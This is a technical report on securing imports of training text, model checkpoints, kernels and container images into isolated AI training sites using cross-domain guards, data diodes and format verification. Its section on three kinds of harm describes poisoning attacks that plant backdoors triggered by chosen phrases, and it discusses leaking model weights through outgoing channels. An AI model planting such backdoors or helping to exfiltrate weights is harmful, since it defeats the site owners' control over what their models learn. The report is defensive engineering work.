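# Adapting cross-domain guard practices to importing training data, model checkpoints and code into isolated AI environments

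## What a guard does, and what an AI training site has to import

A cross-domain solution is a system that controls what passes between two computer networks with different security policies and levels of trust. Its guard inspects each item and decides whether it may pass. Guards come from military and intelligence work. According to *Security Guards for the Future Web* (Reed, Bryson and colleagues, 2004), a report from the US research organization MITRE, security officials at first allowed no connections between Top Secret, Secret and unclassified networks. Organizations began to install guards when the need to share information across those networks became too pressing to refuse.

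A company that trains advanced AI models may want an isolated network of the same kind, so that nobody can steal the models or tamper with them. The draft Security Level 5 standard for AI developers is written with such sites in mind. But a training site needs text to train on, existing models to build on and a steady supply of software, and most of this comes from outside. Guards were developed for short messages with a fixed layout. It is much less clear how much protection they provide when the item at the boundary is seventy terabytes of web text or a program in machine code.

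### Security domains, high side and low side

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines a security domain as one or more systems that operate under a single consistent security policy and are controlled by one organisation. Adam (2024), in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a US Department of Defense briefing, quotes an American definition that also requires a single security level. The term also covers systems that hold no state secrets. Adam's examples include the data bus inside a vehicle, and the Australian publication's examples include a test network and the open internet, which counts as a domain with no defined policy and unbounded risk.

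When two domains connect, the more trusted one is the high side and the less trusted one is the low side. If both have the same classification, then under the Australian guidance the owner of the cross-domain solution takes responsibility for the high side and treats every other connected domain as low. For an AI company, the training site is therefore the high side, and everything else, including the company's own office network, is the low side.

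Reed and colleagues observe that a guard passing data from high to low mainly has to prevent unauthorized release, while a guard passing data from low to high mainly has to keep out malicious content. Importing is the low-to-high case, but it can also lead to unauthorized release. An attacker may send malicious software up to open a leak back down, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre lists as a separate threat. At a training site, the most valuable target for such a leak is the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The site therefore has a reason to build its import path around a data diode, which is hardware that lets data travel in one direction only.

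According to Adam, a firewall restricts connections that are open by default, whereas a cross-domain solution allows connections that are closed by default. A firewall also tends to forward the sender's network traffic once it has approved it. A cross-domain solution instead performs a protocol break, which means it ends the sender's connection at the boundary and carries only the payload onward over a separate, simpler connection.

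### One message through a guard

Military units use contact reports to tell others what they have detected. A contact report has a known set of fields, such as the originator, the position and the time. *Automatic information sanitizer* (Brown, Marso and Savage, 2002), a US patent application, describes a machine that removes secrets from such reports as it moves them from high to low, and gives more detail than most vendors publish. An import guard goes through much the same steps with different rules.

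An input module first receives the message in segments, using the source network's protocol, and assembles them into one complete message. The machine then parses the message, using a stored specification for its format to split it into lines, the lines into fields and, where necessary, the fields into sub-fields. At each level it can check which characters appear, whether the length falls between a minimum and a maximum, and whether the checksum is correct. Parsing produces a plain internal list of names and values.

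Rules then work on the list. In Brown and colleagues' design each rule pairs a condition with an action: if the message contains this field, delete it; if it gives a position, round the position to a coarser value; if it contains a word from a forbidden list, remove the word. On an import path the rules would look for malformed or dangerous values instead. A latitude has to lie between −90 and 90, and a unit's name has no business containing control characters. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the US government's catalogue of security controls, mentions limits on field length, restricted character sets and permitted ranges of values among the checks a filter can make. (A filter is a component of a guard that checks or changes one type of content.)

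After the rules have run, the guard writes a new message from the list, in the format that the destination expects. It doesn't pass on the original bytes, so anything an attacker hid between the fields or after the end of the message is left behind. NIST rates conversion into a normalized form among the most effective ways to stop malicious attacks. *DFDL and Cybersecurity* (2025), a set of slides from the Apache Software Foundation, explains that while an incoming file is only claimed to be in Format X, the outgoing file is in that format "by construction", because a program wrote it from the format's specification. The slides concern Daffodil, an open-source parser that reads format descriptions written in a standard language, DFDL, so supporting a new format requires a new description but no new parsing software.

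Before release, a separate component examines the result. In Brown and colleagues' design, this component has its own set of rules, which an operator writes under two-person control. It confirms that the earlier stage did its work and that the header, body and security markings are correct. If the message passes, it goes to an output module, which delivers it using the destination's own protocol. The guard also keeps a log, and NIST asks for it to record the filtering actions and their results for each message, so that someone can later establish why a message changed or failed. If a message fails, the guard blocks it, strips or modifies the offending part, or quarantines the message, according to policy.

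Current products follow a similar order. Owl Cyber Defense's *XD Bridge ST Datasheet* (2022) describes a product in which data enters through a protocol adapter, passes through filters and a check against the message's schema, crosses an optical diode, passes through a second set of filters and leaves through another adapter.

These checks give strong evidence that the message is well formed but no evidence that it is true. A report that places a ship in the wrong ocean will pass if every field is in range. The checks also take little computation only because the format is small. *Apache Daffodil for Network Traffic Validation* notes that military vehicles traditionally used compact protocols partly so that equipment could validate traffic in real time, and that the traffic has since grown more complex.

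Even in 2002, some messages carried images and could exceed two gigabytes, more memory than many tactical systems had. One version of Brown and colleagues' design separated the text from the image, for instance with a size threshold, and applied the rules only to the text. The image stayed on disk and moved along with the approved message without having its contents checked.

### The rule that filters obey

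A guard is software, and an attacker who finds a bug in it may get through. Designers therefore require filters to be redundant, always invoked, independent and non-bypassable, a rule that Owl Cyber Defense's *Learn About Commercial Cross Domain Solutions* abbreviates as RAIN.

NIST uses "redundancy" to mean that more than one filter examines each type of data, so that a single failure does not let harmful data through. "Independence" means that those filters use different code and supporting libraries. NIST gives the example of two JPEG filters built on different vendors' JPEG libraries. A picture crafted to exploit one library will probably not exploit the other. NIST also recommends a linear pipeline, in which each filter passes its output to the next, so that filters always run and nothing bypasses them. Parallel arrangements tend to create routes that skip a filter. A supervising program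 confirms that every filter finished without error and in the right order. The process that moves content between pipelines does no filtering of its own, which keeps it simple enough to trust.

Under the rule, two independent filters require two separately written readers for the same format, and somebody has to write and maintain both. NIST also wants guards to stop encrypted data from bypassing inspection, and it counts any encoding that the filters do not recognize as encrypted. On a strict reading, that could include much of what an AI site imports.

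Vendors advertise products that follow this rule. Everfox's *High Speed Guard*, for example, has two filtering engines for this purpose. The detailed American requirements belong to a programme named Raise the Bar. NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* describes the office that runs it. That office keeps its library of standards on Intelink, a government network, so the public knows much more about the principles than about the tests.

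### Four kinds of import

The largest import is the training corpus, the text (or images, or sound) from which a model learns. Much of the text for language models starts with Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, or 360 tebibytes uncompressed (a tebibyte is about 1.1 terabytes). The same pages take up 5.84 tebibytes, in 100,000 files, when reduced to plain text and compressed. Purdue University's research computing centre holds the text of the January 2026 crawl as 100,000 files totalling 6.5 terabytes (Purdue RCAC, 2026).

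A finished training set draws on many such crawls and on other sources. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the usual range at 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens, or about 70 terabytes at roughly four bytes of text per token. The contractor that curated Arcee's data also generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, much of it by rephrasing web pages. So a large share of a corpus may be another model's output, based only indirectly on pages that people published. Although it may well contain source code, a corpus is only data for the model to learn from, and nothing in it needs to run.

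A checkpoint is a file or set of files holding a model's weights and sometimes the state of its training. Kimi K2, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in 2025, has about a trillion weights, which take one terabyte at one byte each and two terabytes at two. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger, because common training methods also keep two running averages for every weight and often a more precise copy of the weight. If each of these takes four bytes and the weight itself takes two, the checkpoint for a model of that size would need about 14 terabytes. The weights are data, but the file can also contain code, because some methods of serialization (writing a program's in-memory objects to a file so that they can be loaded again) allow the file to carry instructions that run when a program opens it.

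Compiled kernels are far smaller. A kernel here is a short program, such as one that multiplies two matrices, translated into machine code for an AI accelerator, and its only use is to be run. One kernel usually takes between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes, though a vendor's library, with variants for each generation of chip, can reach hundreds of megabytes.

A container image is a packaged file system that holds a program and everything it needs to run, including system libraries, the language runtime, the training framework and configuration files. Images for AI training commonly run from several gigabytes to a few tens of gigabytes, much of it accelerator libraries. As with kernels, this is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and sizes vary a lot from site to site. An image is both data and code, and may contain compiled kernels or even a checkpoint.

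A 70-terabyte corpus is 70 billion times the size of a contact report of perhaps a thousand bytes, but cross-domain systems have long handled more than small messages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists the ingestion of bulk operational data into a classified network as a use case, alongside fixed-format messages. AFRL's *X-ARBITOR* (2021), a fact sheet from the US Air Force's research laboratory, describes a guard that handles structured messages, office documents and PDF files, and offers a service for "Extremely Large File Transfer". Such guards process complex files by recursive decomposition, which means they take a document apart into simpler elements, take those apart in turn if necessary, and filter each piece. What an AI site imports therefore differs only in degree from what guards already handle.

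Transfer rates can still differ widely. Everfox advertises more than 9 gigabytes a second for its guard, and typical rates of 23 to 50 gigabytes an hour when users send files through a drop box. The plain text of Common Crawl's August archive would take about 12 minutes to transfer at the first rate and 5 to 12 days at the second. Everfox doesn't specify how deeply data is inspected at either rate, which would be the most useful thing to know. In Nextgov's *Bridging the gap*, two Everfox architects propose cross-domain solutions as a way to train AI models safely on untrusted data, but they don't discuss how a guard would recognize harmful training data.

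### Three ways an import can do harm

Every file format needs a program to read it, and a malformed file can exploit bugs in that program to crash it or take control of it. The Apache Software Foundation bases its case for parsing and rebuilding on this danger, since data labeled as an approved format can crash applications on the secure side. The vulnerable program may be one of the guard's own filters, which is a major reason for making filters independent.

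An import can also run as code, and here a training site differs from the networks that guards usually protect. NIST lists executable code that could disrupt the destination among the things a guard should look for and refuse. On a path meant for position reports, any executable code is suspect, but a training site imports it on purpose. A container image is supposed to contain a program, so finding one there doesn't help a filter decide whether to admit the image. The filter would have to establish that the program is the right one and does only what it should.

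An import can also change what a model learns. In a poisoning attack, someone places material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. The result may be a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular phrase in a user's request. The software that reads the data works correctly, and no foreign code runs. NIST's description of unsanctioned information covers malicious code, disruptive executables and information unfit for release, and a paragraph of poisoned prose is none of these. The closest equivalent in traditional cross-domain transfers is a false position report, which misleads a commander even though every computer involved works correctly.

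A corpus can exploit bugs in the software that reads it or corrupt what the model learns. A checkpoint can do harm in all three ways, because its loader may have bugs, the file may contain executable instructions, and the weights may already contain a backdoor that survives further training. The main risk from kernels and container images is that they contain hostile code, but such code can also corrupt the model during training by altering the arithmetic or the incoming data.

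Distinguishing these harms is useful because a defense against one may have no effect on another. For example, rebuilding a text file from its parsed contents removes stray bytes that could trigger a fault in the program that reads it, but keeps a poisoned sentence because the sentence is part of the contents.

### The argument that guards do not fit

The argument against guarding AI imports in this way is that guards gain their assurance under five conditions, and AI imports break all five. With four kinds of import, that makes twenty separate claims, but the argument doesn't need all of them. For checkpoints, it would be enough if a guard's assurance depends on even one condition that checkpoints fail. The premises are as follows.

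1. **Volume.** A guard needs volumes that filters and people can inspect. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that human reviewers are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and that they do worse as data becomes more verbose or more frequent. Nobody can review trillions of tokens, and on this argument automated filters could examine so much only superficially.

2. **Format.** A guard needs simple, published formats. NIST calls for filters that require "fully enumerated formats", and the Australian guidance treats a short list of permitted data types as an important part of the specification, because confidence in verification falls as data grows more complex. AI imports, the argument continues, arrive in many intricate formats, and the only full account of some of them is the software that reads them.

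3. **Function.** A guard needs objects whose function it can check. A field for latitude has one meaning, and a rule can test it. A trillion weights do not show on inspection what the model will do, and machine code shows it only to someone prepared to spend a long time on analysis.

4. **Recognition.** A guard needs harmful content that a rule can recognize, such as a forbidden word, a known malware signature or a value out of range. NIST itself describes unstructured data, ordinary prose included, as data whose structure does not help anyone to write such rules. A poisoned document may look like any other document.

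5. **Stability.** A guard needs flows that stay much the same after approval. The Australian guidance holds that accepting the risk of one use does not carry over to another, and US approval rules, as Adam outlines them, send a changed cross-domain solution back for testing. AI developers change their data sources, libraries and kernels constantly, so on this premise an approval would be out of date soon after an official signed it.

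## Protocol breaks and one-way transfer at bulk volume

The objection about volume could mean that seventy terabytes would take too long to cross the boundary, or that the data would cross in time but nothing could inspect it on the way. Transfer time is easier to settle because vendors publish transfer rates and researchers have measured a few. The transfer relies on protocol breaks and data diodes, which are easy to confuse with each other and with firewalls and air gaps.

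### Protocol breaks, diodes, proxies and air gaps

Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* explains a protocol break using two machines, a catcher and a thrower. The catcher communicates with the sender in its usual protocol, extracts the payload and passes it to the thrower, which opens its own connection to the destination. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of ending a TCP connection, in which the receiver acknowledges what arrives, and sending the data on by UDP, which has no acknowledgments. Everfox's *High Speed Verifier Turnkey Datasheet* (2025) describes a system in which proxies on separate processors handle the ordinary protocols. Only a simple protocol on raw Ethernet runs between the proxies, so no TCP or IP traffic passes through the checking hardware.

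A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 from two fiber-optic converters and a splitter. They covered the receiver's transmitting port with electrical tape so that no light could travel back. Commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000, and part of the difference pays for assurance. For example, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Gateways* (2026), the current Australian rules, requires a high assurance evaluation for diodes on secret networks.

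A diode alone doesn't remove every danger in the network traffic. In the $70 version, ordinary UDP packets reach the receiver's operating system, and a compromised sender could send them with malformed headers. Owl Cyber Defense sells diodes that strip the headers in hardware, so that only the payload crosses. A protocol break doesn't need a diode, since it can work in both directions.

A firewall proxy also ends one connection and opens another, but it is usually software on a single machine with a two-way link to each network. An attacker who takes over that machine can change its rules, whereas an attacker who takes over the sending side of a diode still cannot receive anything from the far side.

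Organizations can also keep networks air-gapped and carry files between them on removable drives. ANSSI's *Recommandations pour les architectures des interconnexions multiniveaux* (2024), a guide from the French national cybersecurity agency, reports that most links between French classified networks and other networks worked this way. It warns that relying on a person to carry the drive gives a false sense of security. Attackers have built tools, such as USBStealer and Agent.BTZ, that use the drives to steal data from disconnected systems without recruiting an insider. ANSSI therefore wants a mechanism that makes a drive read-only when someone plugs it into the high side.

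The sensible arrangement for a training site is a diode with a protocol break around it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) lists that combination for imports.

### Sending a corpus through a diode

Suppose a site wants to import 60 terabytes of text, stored as 60,000 files of one gigabyte each. Staff on the low side first make and sign a manifest listing each file's name, size and cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. They then copy the files to a sending proxy. Scott Coleman of Owl Cyber Defense points out that each network keeps its normal two-way exchanges with its own proxy, including handshakes and acknowledgments, and that only the hop between the proxies is one-way.

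The sending proxy cuts the files into chunks and the chunks into packets. In pydiode, a program by Story and den Besten, a chunk has 100 packets by default. Each packet starts with a seven-byte header giving the number of packets in the chunk, the packet's place in the sequence and the length of its payload. The header also has a color, red or blue, which alternates so the receiver can tell one chunk from the next.

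Since the receiver cannot request a resend, the sender has to include redundant data from the start. By default, pydiode sends every chunk twice, which covers the loss of up to 100 packets in a row. Error-correcting codes need less redundant data in principle. UDPcast, an older program, can compute 32 extra packets for every 128, and the receiver can then rebuild the original 128 from any 128 of the 160.

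Story and den Besten tested several such programs by sending one gigabit 10,000 times at each setting. Netcat, which adds no spare data, delivered 93.89% of the transfers intact. Lidi, a tool from ANSSI, failed in 0.71% of transfers with its default of 2% spare data and in none with 50%. On Linux, 99.99% of the packet loss they could trace happened because the receiving program emptied its buffer too slowly, and the fiber was hardly ever the cause. Losses came in clusters, so spare packets give better protection if they are separated in the stream from the data they protect.

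Slowing the sender did not always make transfers more reliable. With a receiver that read and wrote in a single thread, only 32.62% of transfers succeeded when the sender was limited to 500 megabits per second, compared with 99.61% with no limit. Lowering the rate in response to packet loss could therefore make the loss worse.

On the high side, the receiving proxy puts the packets in order and holds each chunk until it is complete. It then computes the hash of each finished file and compares it with the one in the manifest. A mismatch means the file is damaged, and a manifest entry with no corresponding file means that file is missing.

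Some damage is likely at this scale. Sixty terabytes is 480,000 gigabits, and a run of 10,000 one-gigabit transfers without a failure is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, about 140 gigabits of the corpus would be damaged. Failures can also be silent. Lidi's receiver never exited after a failed transfer, and UDPcast's receiver once waited for hours, apparently because it had missed the opening packet. The high side therefore needs its own time limit and count of what should have arrived. A newer version of Lidi adds packet reordering and can recover from network interruptions.

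To recover a lost chunk, the site can repeat the whole transfer on a schedule, which doubles the time but requires no message back. Otherwise, somebody on the high side has to tell the low side which files to resend. That message can be short enough to read over a telephone, because a five-digit number identifies any of the 60,000 files. Resending a gigabyte takes about a second. The message is still an export, and the site should treat it as one.

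Some guards, such as Everfox's High Speed Guard, can automatically return files that fail validation to a queue on the source system. This helps honest senders, but it also lets an attacker see which files the filters rejected and adjust the next one. A strict one-way site can't use this feature, so files rejected behind its diode would stay in quarantine on the high side.

### Which attacks this stops

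With a diode and a protocol break in place, an attacker on the low side cannot open a connection to a high-side machine, scan it for open ports or exploit a bug in its handling of TCP. Hostile code that arrives inside a file cannot use the import path to fetch instructions or send out model weights. ANSSI recommends putting the diode ahead of the servers that check files, so that malicious code that takes over one of those servers has no control channel back through the diode. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes a related layout, the diode sandwich, with an intermediate zone between two diodes. A site could put its staging area, the isolated system where imports wait for screening, in that zone.

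None of this depends on what the files contain. A matching hash shows only that the file on the high side is the one on the manifest, so a poisoned document listed there will pass the check. Nexor also notes that an attacker who breaks into the catcher can interfere with the payload. If the manifest is made after that point, the altered file will match it, so whoever prepares the corpus should compute the hashes before the files reach the catcher.

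The limit follows from two old security models. The Bell–LaPadula model, which protects secrets, allows information to flow up to a more secret system but not down. The Biba model, which protects integrity, forbids a trusted system from taking in information from a less trusted one. ANSSI's guide points out that no connection can satisfy both models when one side is higher in both secrecy and integrity, as an AI training site is. A one-way import path protects the site's weights from leaking through that path, but it sends data in the direction Biba forbids, so inspection has to protect integrity. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now describes cross-domain transfer as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, and is retiring its older import pattern.

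### Transfer times, and a factor of eight

A corpus of 15 trillion tokens at four bytes each comes to 60 terabytes. Everfox's datasheet lists throughput of more than 9 gigabits per second for High Speed Guard on a 10-gigabit network. At 9 gigabits per second, the corpus would take about 15 hours to transfer, a petabyte about 10 days, and a one-terabyte checkpoint about 15 minutes. Owl Cyber Defense's *Next-Gen High Speed Data Diode Solutions* (2025) describes diodes that run at up to 100 gigabits per second, which would cut the corpus transfer to 80 minutes. It lists AI training data as a use, but its example is classified research moving out to unclassified systems.

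Everfox's web page about High Speed Guard, *Share Sensitive Intelligence Rapidly*, gives a transfer rate of 9 GB/s (gigabytes), but the datasheet gives 9 Gb/s (gigabits). Only the datasheet's figure is possible on a 10-gigabit network, which carries at most 1.25 gigabytes per second. At 9 Gb/s, the plain text of Common Crawl's August archive takes about an hour and a half to transfer, compared with 12 minutes at the web page's rate.

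The web page and the datasheet also give different speeds for the drop box, the simpler mechanism that collects files from a folder. The web page gives 23 to 50 gigabytes an hour and the datasheet 1.8 to 3 terabytes, about sixty times as much or more. Forcepoint, which sold the guard earlier, gave 25 to 50 gigabytes, so the web page's figure may be an old one. Intelligence Community News' *Everfox launches new high-speed guard* reports that Everfox launched a new version in August 2026, so all of these figures may soon be out of date.

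The NATO catalogue entry *Everfox Data Guard* is harder to interpret because it lists 8.5 gigabits per second over TCP but secure file movement of only "up to 200Gb/hr". If this means gigabits, the 60-terabyte corpus takes 100 days, and if it means gigabytes, 12.5 days. "Gb" is the standard abbreviation for gigabits. That reading also gets weak support from Forcepoint's old range for its drop box, which starts at 25 gigabytes, or 200 gigabits. A buyer would have to ask which unit is meant.

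| Rate | Basis | 1 TB checkpoint | 60 TB corpus | 1 PB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | Owl Cyber Defense, fastest diode | 80 seconds | 80 minutes | 22 hours |
| 9 Gb/s | Everfox datasheet, network rate | 15 minutes | 15 hours | 10 days |
| 1.8–3 TB/h | Everfox datasheet, drop box | 20–33 minutes | 20–33 hours | 14–23 days |
| 0.62 Gb/s | Story and den Besten, test of Lidi | 3.6 hours | 9 days | 5 months |
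| 200 GB/h | NATO entry, read as gigabytes | 5 hours | 12.5 days | 7 months |
| 200 Gb/h | NATO entry, read as gigabits | 40 hours | 100 days | 4.6 years |

Only the fourth row comes from an independent measurement. At its fastest reliable setting, Lidi moved one gigabit in 1.61 seconds over cheap gigabit equipment, and the row's figure is that rate scaled up. Story and den Besten report that commercial vendors publish no data on the reliability of their products. When they repeatedly sent terabit streams between Mac minis, the machines crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours, which is one reason to want such data for long transfers. A transfer that takes days should therefore be able to resume where it stopped.

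### Link speed, inspection speed and parallel lanes

A guard may inspect data much more slowly than its link can carry it. In the NATO entry, the file transfer rate is 19 to 153 times lower than the TCP rate, depending on the unit. The difference may come from scanning and from copying whole files to disk, though the entry doesn't explain it. Oakdoor's *Enabling Secure Browse Down* claims that many hardware units working in parallel can check syntax at the full rate of a 10-gigabit link. Because this inspection checks structure, it suits structured data.

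The obvious way to import data faster is to run parallel lanes, each with its own guard and filters. A site can divide a corpus among them because the documents are mostly independent of each other. Importing 60 terabytes in a day requires 2.5 terabytes an hour, which the site could get from one lane at Everfox's highest drop-box rate, 13 lanes at 200 gigabytes an hour, or 100 lanes at 200 gigabits an hour.

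Vendors use the word "channel" in different ways, which can mislead. Patton's *SFP Data Diodes* describes a 100-gigabit module made of four parallel 25-gigabit channels, so their speeds add up. The 64 channels in Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE* (2024) all share one 10-gigabit diode, so they separate flows without increasing total speed. Arbit's diode limits file size only by the disk space on its proxies. A 14-terabyte checkpoint saved as one file therefore needs 14 terabytes free on the proxies, while the same checkpoint split into a few hundred files can pass through proxies with much less space.

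Each extra lane needs its own hardware, filters and logs. Someone also has to keep the rules identical across all lanes, because an attacker needs only one lane with an outdated filter. Everfox says one administration server can manage ten or more guards, so a hundred lanes might need up to ten of those servers as well.

The computing needed for automated checks of text at this volume is probably affordable. If a simple filter checks 50 megabytes of text per second on one processor core, which is a guess, keeping up with 9 gigabits per second would take 23 cores, and twice that for two independent filters. A check fifty times slower would need about 1,100 cores for each filter, perhaps a dozen large servers, which is a small purchase for a company that trains frontier models. But adding lanes doesn't increase how much human reviewers can check or make a shallow check more thorough.

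### When encrypted drives are faster

When data is moved on drives, the total time includes filling the drives, transporting them and reading them at the other end. People tend to forget the filling and reading. Amazon's Snowball, a rugged storage device that customers fill and ship, holds up to 210 terabytes but loads through a 10-gigabit port. Filling it with 60 terabytes takes about 13 hours, and emptying it at the same rate takes another 13, for a total of about 26 hours plus travel. A 9-gigabit diode transfers the same amount in 15 hours.

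Drives are faster than a network transfer when the network path is slow or when many drives are used in parallel. A single Snowball is more than a week faster than a guard that moves 200 gigabytes an hour. Moving a petabyte takes just under five days with five devices filled and emptied in parallel, including a day of transport, compared with ten days through one 9-gigabit diode and 22 hours through a 100-gigabit diode. Drives may also be the only choice for a site without a fast external connection.

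Amazon is moving away from shipping devices. It will end support for Snowball in its commercial regions on December 31, 2026, except for some government customers with active jobs. It now promotes buildings where customers plug in their own drives instead, and AWS (2026) announced six more in February. ITPro's *AWS opens physical sites for fast data uploads* reports speeds of up to 400 gigabits per second and prices of up to $500 an hour. At that speed, 60 terabytes takes 20 minutes if the drives can be read that fast. These sites upload to Amazon's cloud, but an isolated training site could build a similar room at its own boundary.

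If the key travels separately, encryption stops a thief from reading a drive in transit, and authenticated encryption also reveals tampering. The staging area has to decrypt the data before any filter can inspect it. Inspection then takes as long as it would for data sent over a wire, so shipping drives saves no time if the filters are the bottleneck. The site should also keep or destroy every drive that has been inside the isolated environment, since a drive that leaves can carry data out.

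### Quick fixes and error reports

Fixes can be sent in through a diode. At 9 gigabits per second, a 100-megabyte patch crosses in under a tenth of a second, so any delay comes from checks and approvals. ANSSI's guide uses software updates as its example of a transfer that can wait for a human check, but that wait is harder to accept when a missing library has stopped a training run. A site can reduce such waits by importing a large mirror of approved packages, source code and documentation in advance.

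Error reports are harder to handle because they travel outward. An engineer outside the site cannot see the log of a failed run or test a fix on the affected machine. Under the Australian rules for secret networks, any outgoing path must be separate from the incoming path and have its own independent controls. ANSSI asks the designer to document every covert channel that an outgoing path leaves open.

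A strict limit on the size of outgoing reports removes much of the danger. If the site lets out 10 kilobytes a day, enough for a few short error messages, a thief would need about 270,000 years to extract a one-terabyte checkpoint. But 10 kilobytes could carry a password or the outline of a secret training method on the first day, so a person still has to read or retype each report. Engineers working inside the site would have to do most of the debugging. This is tolerable for corpora and checkpoints, which a site imports in occasional large batches, but a heavy burden for code that engineers change every day.

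## Format verification of training corpora

A file can cross a diode intact and still take over the program that opens it. Guards counter this danger with format verification, which means checking that every byte of an item fits a published specification. Contrary to the premise about formats, this can work for training corpora as well as for position reports, because a model learns from arrays of numbers. A site can prepare these arrays outside and import them in place of the original web pages, PDFs, photographs and video, which are among the hardest formats to check.

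### What a format check tests

The Australian Signals Directorate lists several checks that people often treat as the same. An extension check reads the end of the file's name. A file type check reads the header to identify the file's type. An antivirus scan searches for malicious code. Only a file format check compares the file with the specification for its format.

Everfox illustrates the difference with a company whose customers upload PDFs. An attacker can upload a script with the extension .pdf, then a genuine PDF with a link that makes the system run the script. Opening every upload in a PDF reader would expose the fake. But a genuine PDF can also contain scripts that are hard to find, and a checker thorough enough to find them is itself a complicated program that an attacker can try to take over.

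A file's extension doesn't determine which code will process it. Pillow, the most widely used image library for Python, recognizes FlashPix images by their content, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Flaw in Python's Popular Pillow Image Library Allows Code Execution* (2026). A file that ends in .jpg can therefore reach the FlashPix decoder.

In *Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, Bratus sets a much stricter standard, based on the SafeDocs program at DARPA, the US military's research agency. It calls for engineers to describe a format down to the individual bit in a machine-readable model, then generate the checking code from that model instead of writing it by hand. The model also has to cover the relationships between fields. For example, a message might declare an outer object of 100 bytes that contains an inner object of 200. Each length is legal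 by itself, but a program that reserves memory for the outer object and copies in the inner one will overwrite adjacent memory.

Bratus wants software to treat every deviation from the specification as fatal, and advises against "input sanitization", which scans for known bad sequences and changes them into something harmless. Attackers get around such fixes, and sometimes use them to turn a harmless input into a dangerous one. The Australian rules, by contrast, require gateways to sanitize files, for instance by removing macros from Office documents. Repairing files makes some sense for an office guard because somebody is waiting for the document, but a training corpus doesn't need any particular web page. If a strict checker rejected 1% of the pages in Common Crawl's August archive, the importing site would lose about 21 million pages and still have more than two billion.

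### Transform and verify

A strict checker for PDF or video would be a large program with its own bugs, so transform and verify avoids using one. A complex parser on the low side converts each item into a simple format, and a small independent verifier checks only that format before the item crosses.

Everfox sells an appliance that works this way. A server on the low side takes a document apart, including anything embedded in it, and writes the contents into a plain internal structure. It drops embedded items that it cannot convert, and a file that fits none of its parsers doesn't cross. The verifier is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the manufacturer configures for one task. A server on the high side then builds a new document from the verified structure. Vendors call this process content disarm and reconstruction. Everfox's extraction software doesn't try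 to recognize malicious content, so the method doesn't depend on an attack being already known.

An attacker may well take over the low-side server, but the design tolerates this because the server's only route to the protected network runs through the verifier, which passes only well-formed structures. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* explains that vendors don't do everything in hardware because chips of this kind handle complex data structures poorly. Glasswall takes the phrase "transform and verify" from the UK's older import pattern. SafeDocs applied the same idea to the formats themselves. According to DARPA's *Safe Documents*, its researchers looked for a simpler subset of a format, then built verified parsers for the subset and translators to convert existing files into it.

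How much a conversion helps depends on the output format. GCSB's *Data Import and Export* (2025), part of New Zealand's government security manual, advises agencies to convert imports into another format because this destroys most malicious active content. The Australian Signals Directorate gives Word to PDF and PDF to plain text as examples. Converting Word to PDF removes the macros but produces another complex format, whereas converting to plain text leaves the high side with almost nothing to parse.

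### How often parsers fail

The record of the past two years suggests that exploitable bugs in PDF readers and image decoders are common enough to justify the effort of format verification. Intruder's *CVE-2025-43300* (2025) describes a memory error in Apple's image software that a crafted picture could trigger, and repeats Apple's statement that attackers may have used it against specific people. The Hacker News' *Apple Patches CoreGraphics Flaw Possibly Exploited in Targeted Attacks* (2026) reports that Apple fixed another graphics flaw in September 2026 and issued a similar warning.

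Tools that AI developers use have the same weakness. Most machine-learning projects include Pillow, and its October 2026 release fixed a FlashPix flaw that let a crafted image run an attacker's command as soon as a program opened it, if an optional package was installed. Nobody is known to have exploited it. Corpus builders also need to extract text from PDFs, which Apache Tika can do. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-66516 Detail* describes a critical flaw in Tika that a crafted form inside a PDF could trigger.

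AI has also made such flaws much cheaper to find. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic's model found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, the library behind most online video. The flaw was in the decoder for H.264, a common video format. The decoder counted the slices of a frame with a 32-bit number but recorded them in a table of 16-bit numbers. In a frame with 65,536 slices, one slice received the number that the table used for "no slice", and the program wrote outside its memory. Years of automated testing had missed this. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn the flaw into a working attack, but the same search, which cost about $10,000, found others in the H.264, H.265 and AV1 decoders. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-N0ZPQQQ6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* and *ANT-2026-NGTJ413W · ffmpeg/ffmpeg* describe two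 more high-severity flaws, both in audio decoders. The security company AISLE used its own AI system on FFmpeg and counted 21 valid findings, three of which could help an attacker run code.

Exploits also take less time to develop now. *HEIF Heist*, by the security firm Hacktron, describes flaws in a widely used HEIF and AVIF image decoder. These flaws affected products from Meta, Slack, GitHub and others. With a frontier model's help, Hacktron went from a first probe to running code on a remote server in one to three days.

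Defenders have the same models, so maintainers also fix bugs faster, but an isolated site gets every fix late, after checks and approvals. A converter on the low side can run a new version of Pillow the day it is released. Faster discovery of decoder flaws therefore strengthens the case for keeping decoders off the high side.

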